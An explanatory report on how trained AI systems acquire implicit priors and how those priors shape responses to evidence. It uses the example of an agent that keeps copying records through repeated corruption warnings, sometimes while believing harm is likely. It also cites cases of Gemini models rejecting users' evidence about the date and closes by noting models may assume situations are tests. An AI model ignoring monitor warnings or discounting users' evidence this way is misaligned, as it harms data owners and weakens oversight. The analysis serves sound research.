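# Implicit priors in AI systems and how they shape responses to accumulating evidence

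## What a prior is, and what makes one implicit

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns to its hypotheses before seeing a particular piece of evidence, and the posterior is the set it assigns after taking that evidence into account. Statisticians usually write their priors down, but a trained AI system's priors are implicit. The system acquires them as a by-product of learning to predict text or complete tasks. Its developers never see a list of them and can infer them only from how the system responds to evidence.

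Suppose a software agent is copying a company's customer records to a new server, and after each batch a monitoring program warns that the copy may be corrupting data. The agent reads the same warning seven times and keeps copying. This would be reasonable if the agent assumed that corruption almost never happens (a low prior), that the monitor issues warnings about everything (a low opinion of the warning), or that a corrupted copy does little harm because the original is intact (a willingness to carry on despite believing the warning). The agent's behavior can look exactly the same from outside in all three cases.

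This report uses several terms from machine learning. A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Pretraining sets them by having the model predict the next fragment in a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning then adjusts them. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. An agent is a model with access to tools. It can run a command, read the result and choose its next step without a person deciding each one.

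### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the agent gives corruption a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. It also assumes that the monitor warns on 90% of batches when data are being corrupted and on 30% when nothing is wrong (the false-alarm rate). The likelihood ratio of one warning is then 90/30, or 3. The first warning brings the odds to 3 to 999, a probability of 0.3%, so carrying on looks sensible.

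Suppose the warnings are independent, meaning that, given the true state of the copy, one warning doesn't change the probability of the next. Then each new warning triples the odds again. After five warnings the odds are 243 to 999, a probability of about 20%. After seven they are 2,187 to 999, or about 69%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In base ten the agent starts at log-odds of −3.0, each warning adds 0.48, and the seventh carries the total past zero, where the odds are even. The prior fixes where the sum starts and has no effect on the size of the steps. Cutting the prior a thousandfold, to one in a million, only postpones even odds from the seventh warning to the thirteenth. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses this running sum to measure how far evidence moves a model regardless of where it began, and calls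 it the cumulative weight of evidence. (The weight of a belief, defined below, is a different quantity.)

A prior of exactly zero is the exception, since zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. Similarly, evidence cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that is missing from the reasoner's list. Wu (2026) stresses in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that Bayes' theorem relates probabilities over a domain somebody has already specified, and does not explain where that domain came from. The probabilities also depend on how the reasoner divides up the domain. In an example Wu takes from Hume, a die has one marking on four faces and another on the remaining two, so equal chances for the faces give unequal chances for the markings.

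### The evidence model and the decision rule

The agent assumed both the 90% and 30% figures and the independence of the warnings. These make up its evidence model, which is its set of assumptions about how reliable its signals are and how far they depend on one another. Suppose the agent instead assumes that the monitor reads one stored value and repeats the result after every batch. After the first warning, the other six would come whether or not the data were intact, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The probability of corruption then stays at 0.3% instead of rising to 69%, although the prior and the seven messages are the same.

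Not everyone draws the line between prior and evidence model here. The LessWrong essay *priors as mathematical objects* counts beliefs about a mammogram's accuracy as part of one's "prior information", along with the frequency of breast cancer. This is mathematically valid because a single joint distribution over hypotheses and observations contains both. For warnings, the narrower usage is more helpful because it separates a low prior, which enough independent warnings will eventually overcome, from a belief that the warnings are copies, which leaves an agent largely unmoved by more of them.

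The prior and the evidence model give the agent a probability, and a decision rule turns that probability into an action by weighing how bad each kind of error would be. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use the standard form: if missing a real problem is r times as bad as a false alarm, a reasoner that minimises expected loss should act once the probability of a problem exceeds 1/(r + 1). With r = 9 the threshold is 10%, and with r = 19 it is 5%. Researchers who fit models to behaviour often model this step separately. For instance, *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) describes each participant in a sampling game partly by how it accumulates evidence and partly by how it converts the resulting belief into a choice. That conversion can range from always taking the most probable option to picking nearly at random.

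Here are four versions of the copying agent, all of which treat the warnings as independent. The numbers are illustrative.

| Agent | Prior for corruption | Likelihood ratio of each warning | Stops above | Probability after seven warnings | Stops at warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 10% | 69% | 5th |
| Low prior | 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 10% | 2.1% | 9th |
| Low opinion of the warning | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 10% | 0.2% | 50th |
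| Willing to carry on | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 80% | 69% | 8th |

The last three agents all continue through seven warnings, but only the one in the bottom row does so while thinking it is probably corrupting the data.

Watching for longer would identify the agent that considers the warning weak evidence, but it would not reliably distinguish a low prior from a willingness to carry on. An agent stops when prior odds × r × the combined likelihood ratio exceeds 1, so prior odds and r affect its decision only through their product. The willing agent has prior odds of 1 to 999 and r = ¼. An agent with r = 9 and a prior of about 1 in 36,000 has the same product, so it would stop at the same moment under any sequence of evidence. After seven warnings, however, it would put the probability of corruption at 6%, while the willing agent would put it at 69%. Telling the two apart requires another measurement,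 such as each agent's stated probability or its response to a change in the stakes.

### Content and weight

A prior is more than a single number. Suppose two people are about to see a coin tossed and both give heads a probability of 0.5. One knows nothing about the coin. The other has handled many coins and expects this one to be close to fair. Statisticians represent such beliefs with the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, that act like heads and tails already seen. After k heads in n tosses, the predicted probability of heads is

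(α + k) / (α + β + n)

The ignorant observer has the prior Beta(1,1) and the experienced one has Beta(50,50). After the coin lands heads eight times out of eight, the first predicts heads with probability 9/10 and the second with probability 58/108, or about 0.54.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call these two aspects of a belief its content and its weight. The content is what the belief predicts now, 0.5 for both observers before the first toss. The weight is the number of new observations the belief is worth: 2 for Beta(1,1) and 100 for Beta(50,50). No single prediction reveals the weight, but the response to new evidence does. Show the observer m new tosses, and let S be the difference between its prediction after all heads and its prediction after all tails. The prior is then worth m(1 − S)/S observations. Eight tosses can take the ignorant observer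 anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, so S is 0.8 and the formula returns 2. For the experienced observer S is only 0.074, and it returns 100. (In the language models that Li and colleagues tested, the weight of a belief often failed to match the amount of evidence behind it.)

An agent's expectation about false alarms is also a belief of this kind. Two agents may both expect half of a monitor's warnings to be genuine, one with a weight of 2 and the other with a weight of 100. If eight warnings in a row then prove genuine, the first agent will put the chance that the ninth is genuine at 90%, and the second will put it at 54%.

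Priors that give the same probability to the next observation can lead to different updates once it is made. *Priors as Mathematical Objects* gives the example of drawing balls from an urn without replacement. A reasoner who knows that the urn held five red and five white balls will, after drawing a red one, lower the probability that the next is red from 1/2 to 4/9. A reasoner who started out thinking every mixture equally likely will raise it from 1/2 to 2/3. A reasoner who gives equal probability to every possible sequence of colours will stay at 1/2 however many balls are drawn, learning nothing about the next ball despite applying Bayes' rule correctly. In this broad sense, a prior is a probability distribution over whole sequences of observations. A companion essay, *Inductive Bias*, suggests understanding the built-in assumptions of any learning algorithm in the same way.

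### What "implicit" claims

An implicit prior is a prior that is not written down anywhere but would make a system's behaviour a correct Bayesian response to its evidence. The system behaves as if it had this prior, but the network need not store a probability for "the monitor is wrong" or compute anything resembling Bayes' rule.

The complete class theorem, a result in decision theory, justifies describing a system as having an implicit prior. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. As *On Experiments* (2025) states the theorem, a rule is admissible exactly when it is the Bayesian choice for some prior, so picking an admissible algorithm amounts to picking a prior. (The general proof needs some technical conditions.) This version assumes fixed costs. *What is value* notes that when the costs are also unknown,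 an admissible rule is optimal for at least one pair of prior and cost function, and the pair need not be unique. *Observing the Observer (I)* goes further, claiming that such a pair always exists for observed decisions, so a Bayesian reading of behaviour is always possible. If the costs can be anything, this is true but tells us almost nothing, because any behaviour is optimal for a reasoner that is indifferent to every outcome. An implicit prior is informative only to the extent that something else constrains the costs and the evidence model.

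Researchers who study human perception have already run into this problem. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) gives the example of people who stop short of a target, who may believe that targets tend to be near or may consider overshooting worse than undershooting. When the researchers simulated such data and tried to recover both the prior and the loss function, the two estimates were correlated and the errors were larger than when only one was unknown. *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* proves that, for a common family of loss functions, a change of prior can exactly offset a change of loss function when sensory noise is small and constant.

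Smolin and Wilder tested whether language models are coherent enough for any of this. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked sixteen questions, some about probabilities and some about decisions. From a model's answers to some of the questions, they inferred a single number, its degree of belief, and used it to predict the model's other answers. This worked well for the most capable models, with pairs of answers ranked correctly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decision thresholds shifted with the framing, often rising when the same decision was presented as a bet. Such a model may have no single implicit prior, since each wording would imply a different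 one.

Even the good results concern one-off decisions, and they recover the belief a model holds about a case after reading it. The prior is the belief it held before reading, and finding that also requires knowing how the belief changes as evidence arrives. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether "belief" is the right word for what they found. Wu is more demanding, and argues that correct posterior predictions alone do not show how a system acquired the content of a judgement or whether the system believes that content.

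### Learned priors and prompted assumptions

A language model's predictions can change in two ways. Training changes the model's parameters, which affects every later conversation. In-context updating leaves the parameters unchanged, and the text the model reads affects its predictions only while that text remains in its context. The copying agent's response to its seven warnings is in-context updating, while its expectations before the first warning may be a learned prior.

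They may also come from the prompt, the text an agent receives before it starts work. If an operator has written there that the monitor is oversensitive, an agent that discounts the warnings is using the operator's assumption, and its training explains only why it accepted that assumption. A model's own chain of thought can shift its beliefs too. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before the answer.

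Assumptions stated in a prompt differ in how they ought to respond to evidence. Li and colleagues distinguish being told a rate from being instructed to assume one. A statement such as "this coin lands heads 90% of the time" is testimony, and its weight depends on how much the listener trusts the source. By their formula, if a listener is 95% sure that the source is right and knows nothing else about the coin, eight tosses with only two heads reduce that trust to about 0.4%, and the listener then predicts heads with a probability of roughly 0.30. An instruction to treat the probability as 90% regardless of any observations is a constraint of infinite weight, and an agent that follows it will still answer 0.90 after a thousand tails.

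The same difference separates "this monitor is usually wrong" from "ignore this monitor". An agent that takes the first sentence as testimony should start to trust the monitor if its warnings keep proving genuine, while an agent that obeys the second will never act on them, whatever it believes about the data. If the prompt doesn't mention the monitor, the false-alarm rate that the agent assumes at the first warning must come from its parameters.

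## How training gives a system its priors

A network that learns by prediction gets its prior from how often each situation occurs in its training data. This follows from how training scores its predictions. Most language models are scored with log-loss. If the network gave probability q to what came next, its loss is −log q, which is zero when q = 1 and grows without limit as q approaches zero. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss.

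Suppose that 1,000 training episodes contain a warning, that 10 of them involve a real hazard, and that the rest of each episode reveals which kind it was. If nothing distinguishes the episodes at the moment of the first warning, the network has to give them all the same probability of a hazard, q. Its total loss on that question is

−10 ln q − 990 ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = 10/1,000, or 1%. The loss there is about 56, compared with 70 at q = 0.1%, 127 at q = 10% and 693 at q = 50%. The ideal predictor therefore starts at 1%, although nobody entered that number. If 10% of warnings are genuine once the system is in use, it will still start at 1%.

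Through the same counting, training gives the predictor a model of the evidence as well as a prior, and this model determines how it responds to a second warning. Suppose the warning repeats in 9 of the 10 hazardous episodes and in 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Of the 108 episodes with a repeat, 9 are hazardous, so predicting 9/108, or 8.3%, minimizes the loss. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since prior odds of 10 to 990 times a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 are 1 to 11. If every false alarm in the training data had repeated, the second warning would slightly lower the probability of a hazard, from 1% to 9/999, or 0.9%.

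### The general result

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derives this for any collection of tasks. Training picks a task θ with probability P(θ), then draws a sequence τ from that task with probability P(τ|θ). The predictor sees the sequence but not the task. Let π(τ) be the probability the predictor gives to the whole sequence, which is the product of its step-by-step predictions. The derivation has four steps.

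1. The expected loss is Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ|θ) [−log π(τ)].
2. The bracket doesn't contain θ, so the sum over tasks can come first. Writing P(τ) for Σ_θ P(θ)P(τ|θ), the expected loss becomes −Σ_τ P(τ) log π(τ).
3. This equals the entropy of P, which no predictor can change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from P, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when π(τ) = P(τ), the average of the tasks weighted by how often training draws them.
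4. Dividing the probability of a sequence by the probability of its beginning gives the prediction for the next observation x_t after the past x_<t:

π(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_θ P(θ | x_<t) P(x_t | θ, x_<t)

The weights P(θ | x_<t) are the posterior probabilities of the tasks, and P(θ) is the prior. So the best predictor behaves as if it started with the training frequencies and applied Bayes' rule at every step.

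Training also determines the weight of the prior. The ideal predictor has the prior Beta(1,1) when the training coins' biases are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a much heavier prior when the coins are all close to fair.

Suppose that in one training set every monitor's warnings are genuine 1% of the time, while in another, one monitor in a hundred is always right and the rest are always wrong. A predictor trained on either set gives a new monitor's first warning a 1% chance of being genuine. If that warning proves genuine, the predictor trained on the first set still gives the next one a 1% chance, while the predictor trained on the second gives it 100%. The average across training tasks determines a predictor's initial estimate, and the variation between tasks determines how much evidence changes that estimate.

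### From small networks to language models

Ortega and colleagues described meta-learning, in which a slow training process produces a network that learns quickly within a single episode while its parameters stay fixed. They trained a small recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) on sequences of ten coin tosses. Its memory states formed nearly the same lattice as the counts of heads and tails that an ideal predictor would keep. They also argued that meta-learning can happen unintentionally. A network with finite memory that learns from one endless stream of data must keep returning to some memory state, and each return in effect starts a new episode. Its developers have little control over which tasks it learns to expect this way.

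The following year, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained networks with exact Bayesian solutions on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. The two behaved almost identically. The researchers then looked for a translation between the network's internal states and those of the Bayesian agent. The Bayesian agent could reproduce the network's outputs well, but the reverse translation sometimes failed. They suspected that the networks keep redundant distinctions. For example, a network may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently, even though a Bayesian agent is in the same state after both.

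*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) turned the result into a method for giving a network a chosen prior. The user specifies the prior by writing a program that generates artificial datasets. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, then learns to predict a hidden label from the rest of each dataset. The paper proves that the training loss equals, up to a constant, the average divergence between the network's prediction and the exact Bayesian one. On Gaussian processes, statistical models for which the exact answer can be computed, the network's predictions were nearly identical to the exact ones.

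Later work extended this to harder inferences. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to sample from whole posterior distributions. The samples were similar in quality to those from standard statistical methods. *Universal priors* (2026) compares a transformer with the exact Bayes estimator when the training prior contains only two, five or ten distributions. The gap between the two was small relative to the exact estimator's excess error.

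Researchers designed the tasks in all these experiments, but nobody divides pretraining text into tasks. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that documents serve as the tasks. A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model that identifies the kind of document will predict the rest better. The same skill explains in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the most probable continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish", because the examples follow each name with a nationality.

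In Xie and colleagues' mathematical version, each document has a hidden "concept", drawn from a prior, that governs how the text unfolds. They proved that, as the prompt includes more examples, the model's most probable answer becomes the right one for the concept behind the prompt. A bare list of examples is unlikely to appear in ordinary text, but the result still holds if each example provides more information about the concept than the unusual format removes. The proof assumes that the model fits its pretraining distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept has some prior probability.

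No trained model meets the first assumption, but recent evidence suggests that something similar happens in real language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long strings of letters from artificial processes with hidden states. An ideal predictor of such a process must maintain a posterior over those states. Simple linear readouts recovered this posterior from the models' internal activity, explaining 83 to 99% of its variance at the best layer. Replacing the encoded posterior with an unrelated one made the predictions much worse, so the models were using it.

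The researchers had selected 40 processes that the models could predict well, and some findings were weaker or absent in the smallest model. The result also concerns only how the models update, and a model can update soundly from a wrong starting point. For example, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that language models began with a bias towards heads and then updated in a broadly Bayesian way.

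### Where the result breaks

The derivation describes the predictor with the lowest possible average loss on the training distribution. A real network may be too small to represent that predictor, or training may stop before reaching it. Ortega and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that training finds the minimum.

Inputs that never occur in training contribute nothing to the loss, so if no training episode contained more than three warnings, the network's response to a seventh depends on how it generalises. The same is true of the probability it gives to a hazard that never occurred in training. The ideal predictor would keep that probability at zero whatever the evidence, while a real network will produce some small number that its training data did not determine.

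A network can also be trained on too few different tasks. Suppose the training data contain only two kinds of monitor, one whose warnings are genuine 1% of the time and one whose warnings are genuine 5% of the time. The ideal predictor for these data has a prior that includes only those two rates. If it is then given a monitor whose warnings are genuine 60% of the time, it will quickly become confident that this is the 5% kind, and its estimate will never rise above 5%, however many warnings prove genuine. A predictor whose prior covered all possible rates evenly would estimate 58% after six genuine warnings out of ten.

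Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that transformers can behave either way. In each task, a hidden linear rule with eight coefficients connected inputs to noisy outputs, and the network had to predict each new output from up to 16 earlier examples. The researchers varied how many different rules appeared in training and compared the network with two Bayesian predictors. One had a prior containing only the training rules. The other, equivalent to a standard method called ridge regression, had a prior covering all possible rules.

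With up to about 64 training rules, the network behaved like the predictor limited to those rules and did badly on new ones. With many thousands, it came close to ridge regression and could handle new rules. The switch came between 2^14 and 2^15 rules (16,384 and 32,768). Below that threshold, more training data per rule made the network behave more like the limited predictor, and above it, more like ridge regression. Adding layers or widening the network's internal representation raised the threshold, while a stronger penalty on large parameters lowered it.

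Above the threshold, the predictor with the finite list would have scored better than the network on the training rules, so the network was no longer minimising its training loss. Raventós and colleagues therefore called its behaviour non-Bayesian with respect to the training distribution. The network still had an implicit prior, but that prior covered a broader range of rules than the training data did.

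Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offered an explanation of why this happens. They call the predictor with the finite list "memorising" and the one with the broad prior "generalising", and treat training itself as a Bayesian comparison of the two. The log-odds in favour of memorising are

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is the generalising predictor's average loss on the training data minus the memorising predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, estimated as the file size of their compressed code and data. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the network's behaviour. The network's prediction is an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by η.

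Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network favours the simpler, generalising predictor. The memorising predictor is more complex because it has to store every task, but it fits the training data better, and this advantage grows during training until it outweighs the extra complexity. Adding tasks makes the memorising predictor more complex, and the time until its better fit outweighs that complexity grows faster than the number of tasks. Wider networks had a smaller fitted penalty on complexity and memorised more easily.

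With only the three constants fitted across 11 training runs, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs on linear regression, and did comparably well on a task about drawing balls from urns. On the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues also saw a slow drift back to memorising even at high task diversity. This conflicts with Raventós and colleagues' conclusion that, with enough different tasks, further training only brings the network closer to the generalising predictor. It suggests that the threshold marks a very long delay rather than a permanent change. However, Wurgaft and colleagues' formula allows the delay to become effectively infinite where the two predictors give almost the same outputs.

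On this account, a network's prior combines the frequency of tasks in its training data with a preference for simple predictors, and the balance between the two shifts during training. The evidence comes from small networks and from tasks where two predictors account for nearly all of the behaviour. Raventós and colleagues chose linear regression partly because the tasks in a language model's pretraining text are hard to define and count. The value of their threshold therefore can't be applied to language models.

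### Reinforcement learning rewards actions

Log-loss can differ between beliefs that would lead to the same action. In the example with 1,000 episodes, a network that outputs 5% has a loss of about 81, compared with 56 for one that outputs 1%, so training will push the network's output towards 1%. Under reinforcement learning, an agent that stops only when its estimated probability of a hazard exceeds 10% will carry on whether that estimate is 1% or 5%, and will earn the same reward.

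Ortega and colleagues extended their analysis to this setting by replacing log-loss with reward. The ideal agent is still Bayesian, in that it chooses whatever maximises expected reward given the training frequencies and its observations, but training constrains only its choices. This affected how Mikulik and colleagues compared their networks with the ideal. They compared probabilities directly for the prediction tasks, but for the bandit tasks they had to compare the rewards earned, because several policies were equally good.

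The copying agent could be trained in either of two environments. In both, it gains 1 point for finishing without trouble and loses 9 for continuing into a real hazard. In the false-alarm environment, 1% of warnings are genuine and stopping scores 0. In the stopping-penalty environment, 60% of warnings are genuine, but the agent loses 6 points for stopping, perhaps to discourage unfinished jobs.

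| | False-alarm environment | Stopping-penalty environment |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine warnings | 1% | 60% |
| Average score for carrying on | 0.9 | −5 |
| Score for stopping | 0 | −6 |
| Stopping is better if the probability of a hazard exceeds | 10% | 70% |
| Best response to a warning | Carry on | Carry on |

Carrying on wins by a similar margin in both, 0.9 points in one and 1 point in the other, so reward pushes both agents towards ignoring the warning. An agent that has correctly learned the rates of its environment will believe there is a 1% chance of a hazard in the false-alarm environment and a 60% chance in the stopping-penalty environment. The second agent is carrying on despite thinking that something is probably wrong. (The 1% could itself reflect rare hazards or a monitor that warns about everything, and reward doesn't separate those either.)

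The difference matters once conditions change. Suppose both agents move to a job where they know that stopping carries no penalty and ignoring a real hazard still loses 9 points. If they act on their beliefs, the agent from the stopping-penalty environment will stop at the first warning, because 60% is above the new threshold of 10%, and the agent from the false-alarm environment will carry on. But neither environment required its agent to form a belief about hazards. A network that had only learned to continue after warnings would have scored just as well in training, and it would continue in the new job too. An agent's estimate of the hazard rate, if it has one, may come from elsewhere, such as its pretraining.

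A system trained by imitation would have behaved differently in the two environments. Ortega and colleagues describe a scheme in which the network learns, under log-loss, to predict what an expert who knows the true situation would do, and then acts by sampling from its own prediction. An expert who knew whether each warning was genuine would stop only for the genuine ones, even in the stopping-penalty environment, where losing 6 points by stopping is better than losing 9 by carrying on. The imitator would therefore stop at 1% of warnings in the false-alarm environment and at 60% in the stopping-penalty environment, so its behaviour would reveal its hazard estimate. This scores worse than always carrying on, and Ortega and colleagues note that such agents predict the expert optimally but do not maximise expected reward.

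Reinforcement learning also depends on which actions the agent tries. An agent that began by stopping at every warning in the false-alarm environment would score 0 each time, whether or not the hazard was real, so it could not learn from its rewards that 99% of the warnings were false. Ortega and colleagues' template avoids this by starting with nearly random actions and making them more deterministic as training goes on.

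Reward can single out one belief if the stakes vary. Suppose the penalties in the false-alarm environment changed from episode to episode and were visible to the agent, so that stopping was worthwhile when the chance of a genuine warning was above 0.5% in some episodes, 3% in others and 20% in others. An agent that behaved as if 5% of warnings were genuine would stop in the episodes with a 3% threshold and lose reward. With enough different thresholds, only an agent that acted as if the figure were 1% would get the highest score. With a single fixed penalty, every belief on the same side of the threshold earns the same reward.

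## Which priors trained models have been found to hold

The best-documented learned prior in language models concerns the current year. A model's training text stops at some date, its developer releases it months later, and people may then use it for years. A model that correctly learns the date of its data and assumes that date is the present will therefore be wrong for most of the time it is in use.

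### The current year

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) first uses verb tense to find out which year a model assumes it is. English uses "was" after "In 1960 there" and "will" after a year in the future. The researchers prompted models with "In [year] there" for a range of years and recorded the probability of past-tense verbs and of present- or future-tense verbs. A model's implied current year is the first year for which past-tense verbs, as a group, are less probable than present- and future-tense ones. Because the prompt doesn't ask for the date, this measures the expectation the model uses when predicting ordinary text.

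In 13 models that had only been pretrained, the implied year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. A 2024 method, which relies on how well a model predicts dated text, was off by 2.71 years. The prompt contains no hint of the right answer, so the models must have learned the expectation.

Van Adrichem and colleagues could also compare the implied year with the training data for OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. Pretraining had two stages, and the researchers counted which verbs followed the same phrase in samples from each. The counts implied 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. Between the stages, the year implied by the 1-billion-parameter model moved from 2021 to 2023, and the year implied by the 7-billion-parameter model moved from 2022 to 2024. This is roughly what training under log-loss should produce.

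The researchers also asked the models what year it was, using ten different prompts. After pretraining alone, the OLMo 2 models' answers averaged between 2011 and 2016 and varied from prompt to prompt. Supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example conversations, brought the answers to 2023, the most common year in those conversations. To check that the conversations were the cause, the researchers added a fixed number to every year in them and retrained the smaller model. The year it gave shifted by about the same amount, even when the number was 200.

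Users have run into this prior too. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025 and could not convince it that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). The model had training data only through 2024 and at first no internet access, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that it repeatedly dismissed Karpathy's proofs and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. After a Google search, it accepted the date and apologised.

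Earlier that year, a user of Gemini 2.5 posted a similar exchange titled *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. In its chain of thought, the model attributed some 2025 dates to a faulty clock on the user's machine. When the user asked about this, the model apologised for its error, then described 3 April 2025 as "only about a year from now".

These are single conversations that people shared because they were funny, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. They do show that a strong prior about one thing can look like distrust of a source. Suppose a model gives 2025 a probability of 2% and 2024 the other 98%, and assumes that users give the right year 95% of the time and otherwise give the wrong one of the two. When a user says it is 2025, the joint probability is 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 that the user says this and is right, and 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 that the user says this and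 is wrong. The probability that the user is wrong therefore rises from 5% to 0.049 / (0.019 + 0.049), or 72%. The model would appear to distrust its user, although it assumed that users are usually right and only its prior about the date was bad.

### When the prompt contradicts what a model has learned

Telling a model the date does not reliably correct the year implied by its verb tenses. Van Adrichem and colleagues put "The current year is [target year]" in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, for every year from 1900 to 2250. They had fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 model on conversations that began with a similar line. When asked for the year, it gave the target 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the target only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

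Other models showed the same split to varying degrees. The table gives the share of target years that each model matched exactly.

| Model | Stated year | Year implied by verb tense |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Neither column improves steadily with size. The best result for verb tense is only about half, and the model that achieved it stated the right year every time.

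The high figures for the stated year are weak evidence that the models believe it. Most of the target years are absurd as the current year, so a reasoner who took the sentence as testimony should doubt that it is 1905. A model that answers "1905" is probably treating the sentence as an instruction, and its verb tenses show how little that instruction changes the rest of its predictions. An agent told the date may therefore answer correctly when asked and still read a document as though it were a year or two earlier. The second part is a guess, because the experiment did not test whether the year implied by a model's grammar affects its judgement of, for example, the dates in a log file.

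The stated year and the year implied by verb tense also seem to depend on different mechanisms. In the larger OLMo 2 model, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the network's internal activity, at the last token of the year, that carries the tense. Replacing its value with the value from a different year changed the verb accordingly. They found no comparably consistent pathway for the stated year. When they edited the smaller model's parameters to change the tense, the implied year moved to within six years of each of the eight targets, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the stated year changed it and left the tense nearly the same.

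Fine-tuning on shifted years did slightly better. It changed the stated year every time and brought the implied year to within three years of the target for 2017, 2029 and 2041. For the most distant targets, the implied year fell back to the early 2020s.

So it isn't possible to say in general whether models follow their stored knowledge or the prompt. Several of these models usually follow the prompt when asked explicitly about the current year, but training usually determines the response when the year matters only in passing. The researchers suggest that whatever pretraining builds into how a model uses language is hard to change afterwards, while an answer learned in fine-tuning is easy to change. The pattern may differ for facts that are less tied to grammar than the date is.

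### Which sources a model trusts

Training also affects how much weight a model gives a statement based on where it appears. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model above with a control whose fine-tuning conversations had no date line in the system prompt. Given the same sentence about the year, the control stated the target year in 50.7% of cases, while the original fine-tuned model did so in 94.6%. The date line in the fine-tuning data always gave 2023, yet the model learned to use whatever year appeared there. This could be trust in the system prompt or a habit of copying from it. Either would have much the same effect on an agent whose operator has described a monitor as unreliable.

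Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested more directly how models respond to evidence, using a dataset in which the evidence varied in how informative and reliable it was. They measured each model's confidence by asking for it, by reading the probabilities the model gave to its answers, and by sampling several answers and checking how far they agreed. The models' confidence changed much as Bayesian confirmation theory requires when the evidence was true, but departed from the theory with other kinds of evidence.

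In the terms used here, this is a fault in the evidence model. An irrelevant passage should not change a model's confidence, but Kim and colleagues found that performance varied with how irrelevant the evidence was. They also found a bias towards "golden" evidence, the correct supporting passage for a question, and that high confidence after strong evidence did not always mean a correct answer. A model can therefore handle good evidence well and still handle bad evidence poorly, which a test using only true passages would miss. The study came out in April 2025, before the 2026 models discussed below. It covers how models use the evidence they are given, and doesn't establish how reliable a model assumes a source to be when it has been told nothing about it.

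In the Gemini 3 conversation, the model rejected several proofs from the user, Karpathy, and then accepted a search result. The model may give more weight to search tools than to people. But because the search came last, it may also have changed the model's answer only by adding to the evidence Karpathy had already supplied. Separating the two explanations would require giving the model the same information from both sources, in both orders.

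### Test or reality

A model can also have a prior that whatever it encounters is probably not real. This would have been correct in most of its training as an agent, because developers build the tasks and the files, tools and users they involve. They do so because reinforcement learning requires tasks that a program or another model can score.

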